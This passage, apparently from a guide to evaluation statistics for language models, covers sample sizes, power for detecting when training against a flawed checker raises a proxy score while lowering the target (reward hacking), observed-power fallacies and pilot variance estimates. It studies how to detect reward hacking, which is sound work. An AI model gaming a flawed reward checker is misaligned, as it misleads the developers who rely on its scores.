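Messing found a similar pattern on MMLU. Asking every question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the error from using all the available questions first and then varying the prompt wording. Repeating questions makes more sense when there are no more to add, as with the 30 AIME questions from a single year.

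Repeating items can help more than adding new ones when a measurement depends on the square of the answer noise, because averaging K answers divides the variance of the squared noise by K² instead of K. This doesn't apply to an ordinary average score. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best split between items and repeats for judge models whose measurements include this kind of noise.

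### Power for a hacking claim

The 96-episode experiment measured a target loss of 0.064. Arunkumar and colleagues report a standard error of 0.020 for the starting model, which implies a standard deviation of 0.020 × √96, or about 0.196, between episodes. If the two models explained different decisions, a new study would need 2 × 7.85 × 0.196² / 0.064², or about 147, episodes per model to detect a loss of this size with 80% power.

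If both models explain the same decisions, the requirement is multiplied by 1 minus the correlation between their scores. A smaller loss needs many more episodes:

| True target loss | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 147 | 74 | 29 |
| 0.04 | 377 | 188 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 1,507 | 753 | 301 |

The original 96 episodes would be enough for a loss of 0.064 if the correlation were above about 0.35, and for a loss of 0.04 if it were above about 0.75.

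A hacking claim also needs a significant proxy gain. If each test has 80% power and the two estimates are independent, both tests are significant only 64% of the time. For 80% power overall, each test needs about 89% power (√0.80). Planning for 90% each is simpler and works even when the estimates are correlated. Each test then misses in at most 10% of studies, so at least one misses in at most 20%.

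The one-sided tests recommended for this claim offset much of the increase in required episodes. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645 standard errors instead of the two-sided test's 1.96, and 89% power adds 1.25. The multiplier is (1.645 + 1.25)², or 8.38, compared with 7.85 for a single two-sided test with 80% power. The unpaired requirement for the target loss therefore rises from 147 episodes to about 157.

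The two tests don't need equal power when one change is much easier to detect. If the proxy gain is so large that its test almost always passes, the target test needs only 80% power, and 116 episodes are enough. But the proxy gain can also be the harder one to detect. The audit of the flawed checker suggested a proxy gain of only 0.024. With a standard deviation of 0.2 between episodes, detecting that gain with 89% power would take about 1,160 episodes without pairing.

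These figures are for one pair of checkpoints. A claim that the flawed checker usually lowers the target also needs several training runs. The standard deviation between runs in that experiment was about 0.030. Since the starting model is fixed, only the runs with the flawed checker vary. On a fixed set of episodes, a t-test on four of these runs would detect an average loss of 0.064 about 80% of the time.

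Searching for a hack requires even more questions, because correcting for many comparisons raises the threshold for each one. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11.

### Why the observed gap can't supply the power

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power by treating the observed gap as the true one. They then explain that the study had low power and that a larger one would probably have found the effect. Hoenig and Heisey criticized this practice in 2001. The calculation is circular because the observed gap and its standard error already determine the p-value, so the "observed power" is just the p-value on another scale:

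| Two-sided p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.005 | 80% |

Every non-significant result has an observed power below about 50%, whether the study had 30 questions or 30,000. Observed power therefore can't distinguish a study that was too small from one that was large enough and found almost no difference. A confidence interval helps to separate the two cases, because a large study with no effect gives a narrow interval around zero.

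Kotawala's main diagnostic has a related weakness. It divides the number of questions in a test by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power, and calls a pair of models unresolved if the ratio is below 1. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair this ratio adds nothing to the p-value. In effect, a pair counts as resolved only if p ≤ 0.005, so an unresolved gap isn't necessarily within noise. One unresolved pair on MMLU-Pro differs by 0.86 points, with an exact p-value of 0.008.

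Planning a replication around a published gap is subject to the winner's curse. If a study has 50% power and finds a significant gap in the right direction, that gap is on average about 41% larger than the true gap, so a replication planned around it would have only about half the runs or questions it needs.

The gap in the formula should be the smallest one that would change a decision, not the one earlier studies observed. If a developer would reject a reward that lowers accuracy by 3 points, the study should be able to detect a 3-point drop.

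### Estimating the variance from a pilot

A pilot study is much more useful for estimating variances than for estimating the gap. Reveron-Fonseca recommends a short pilot with repeated evaluations before choosing a design. For a comparison of two recipes, the steps are:

1. Train several runs of each recipe and test them all on the same items, with at least two answers per item.
2. For each run and item, compute the variance of the repeated answers, dividing by K − 1. The average of these variances is W.
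3. For each recipe, compute the variance of the runs' average scores and subtract W/(n × K). The remainder, averaged over the two recipes, estimates S.
4. For each item, subtract one recipe's average score from the other's. Compute the variance of these differences over the items and subtract 2W/(R × K). The remainder estimates D.

The subtractions remove answer noise that would otherwise count twice. Wang stresses that this correction matters when each question has only a few answers. Researchers usually set a negative remainder to zero, but that doesn't show that the true variance is zero.

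A small pilot gives a poor estimate of S, the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value after three runs could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, with 95% confidence. Five runs narrow this range to between 0.6 and 2.9 times, and ten runs to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. The required number of runs depends on the square of S, which magnifies these errors. After a pilot of five runs, a cautious researcher can multiply the estimate by about 1.56, a value that the true S exceeds only 20% of the time, but this makes the planned study 2.4 times as large.

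The test-item variances are easier to estimate, because earlier evaluations often contain hundreds of items. Miller suggests estimating them from previous results with many answers per question, and sampling whole groups of related questions if the pilot uses only part of a test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) tested such predictions on held-out results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of reworded grade-school math problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The predictions were typically within a few percent, provided they followed the actual sampling plan, including the number of questions from each source. On SWE-bench, public results from a handful of other systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. Public leaderboards rarely include repeated training runs of one recipe, so researchers usually have to measure S themselves.
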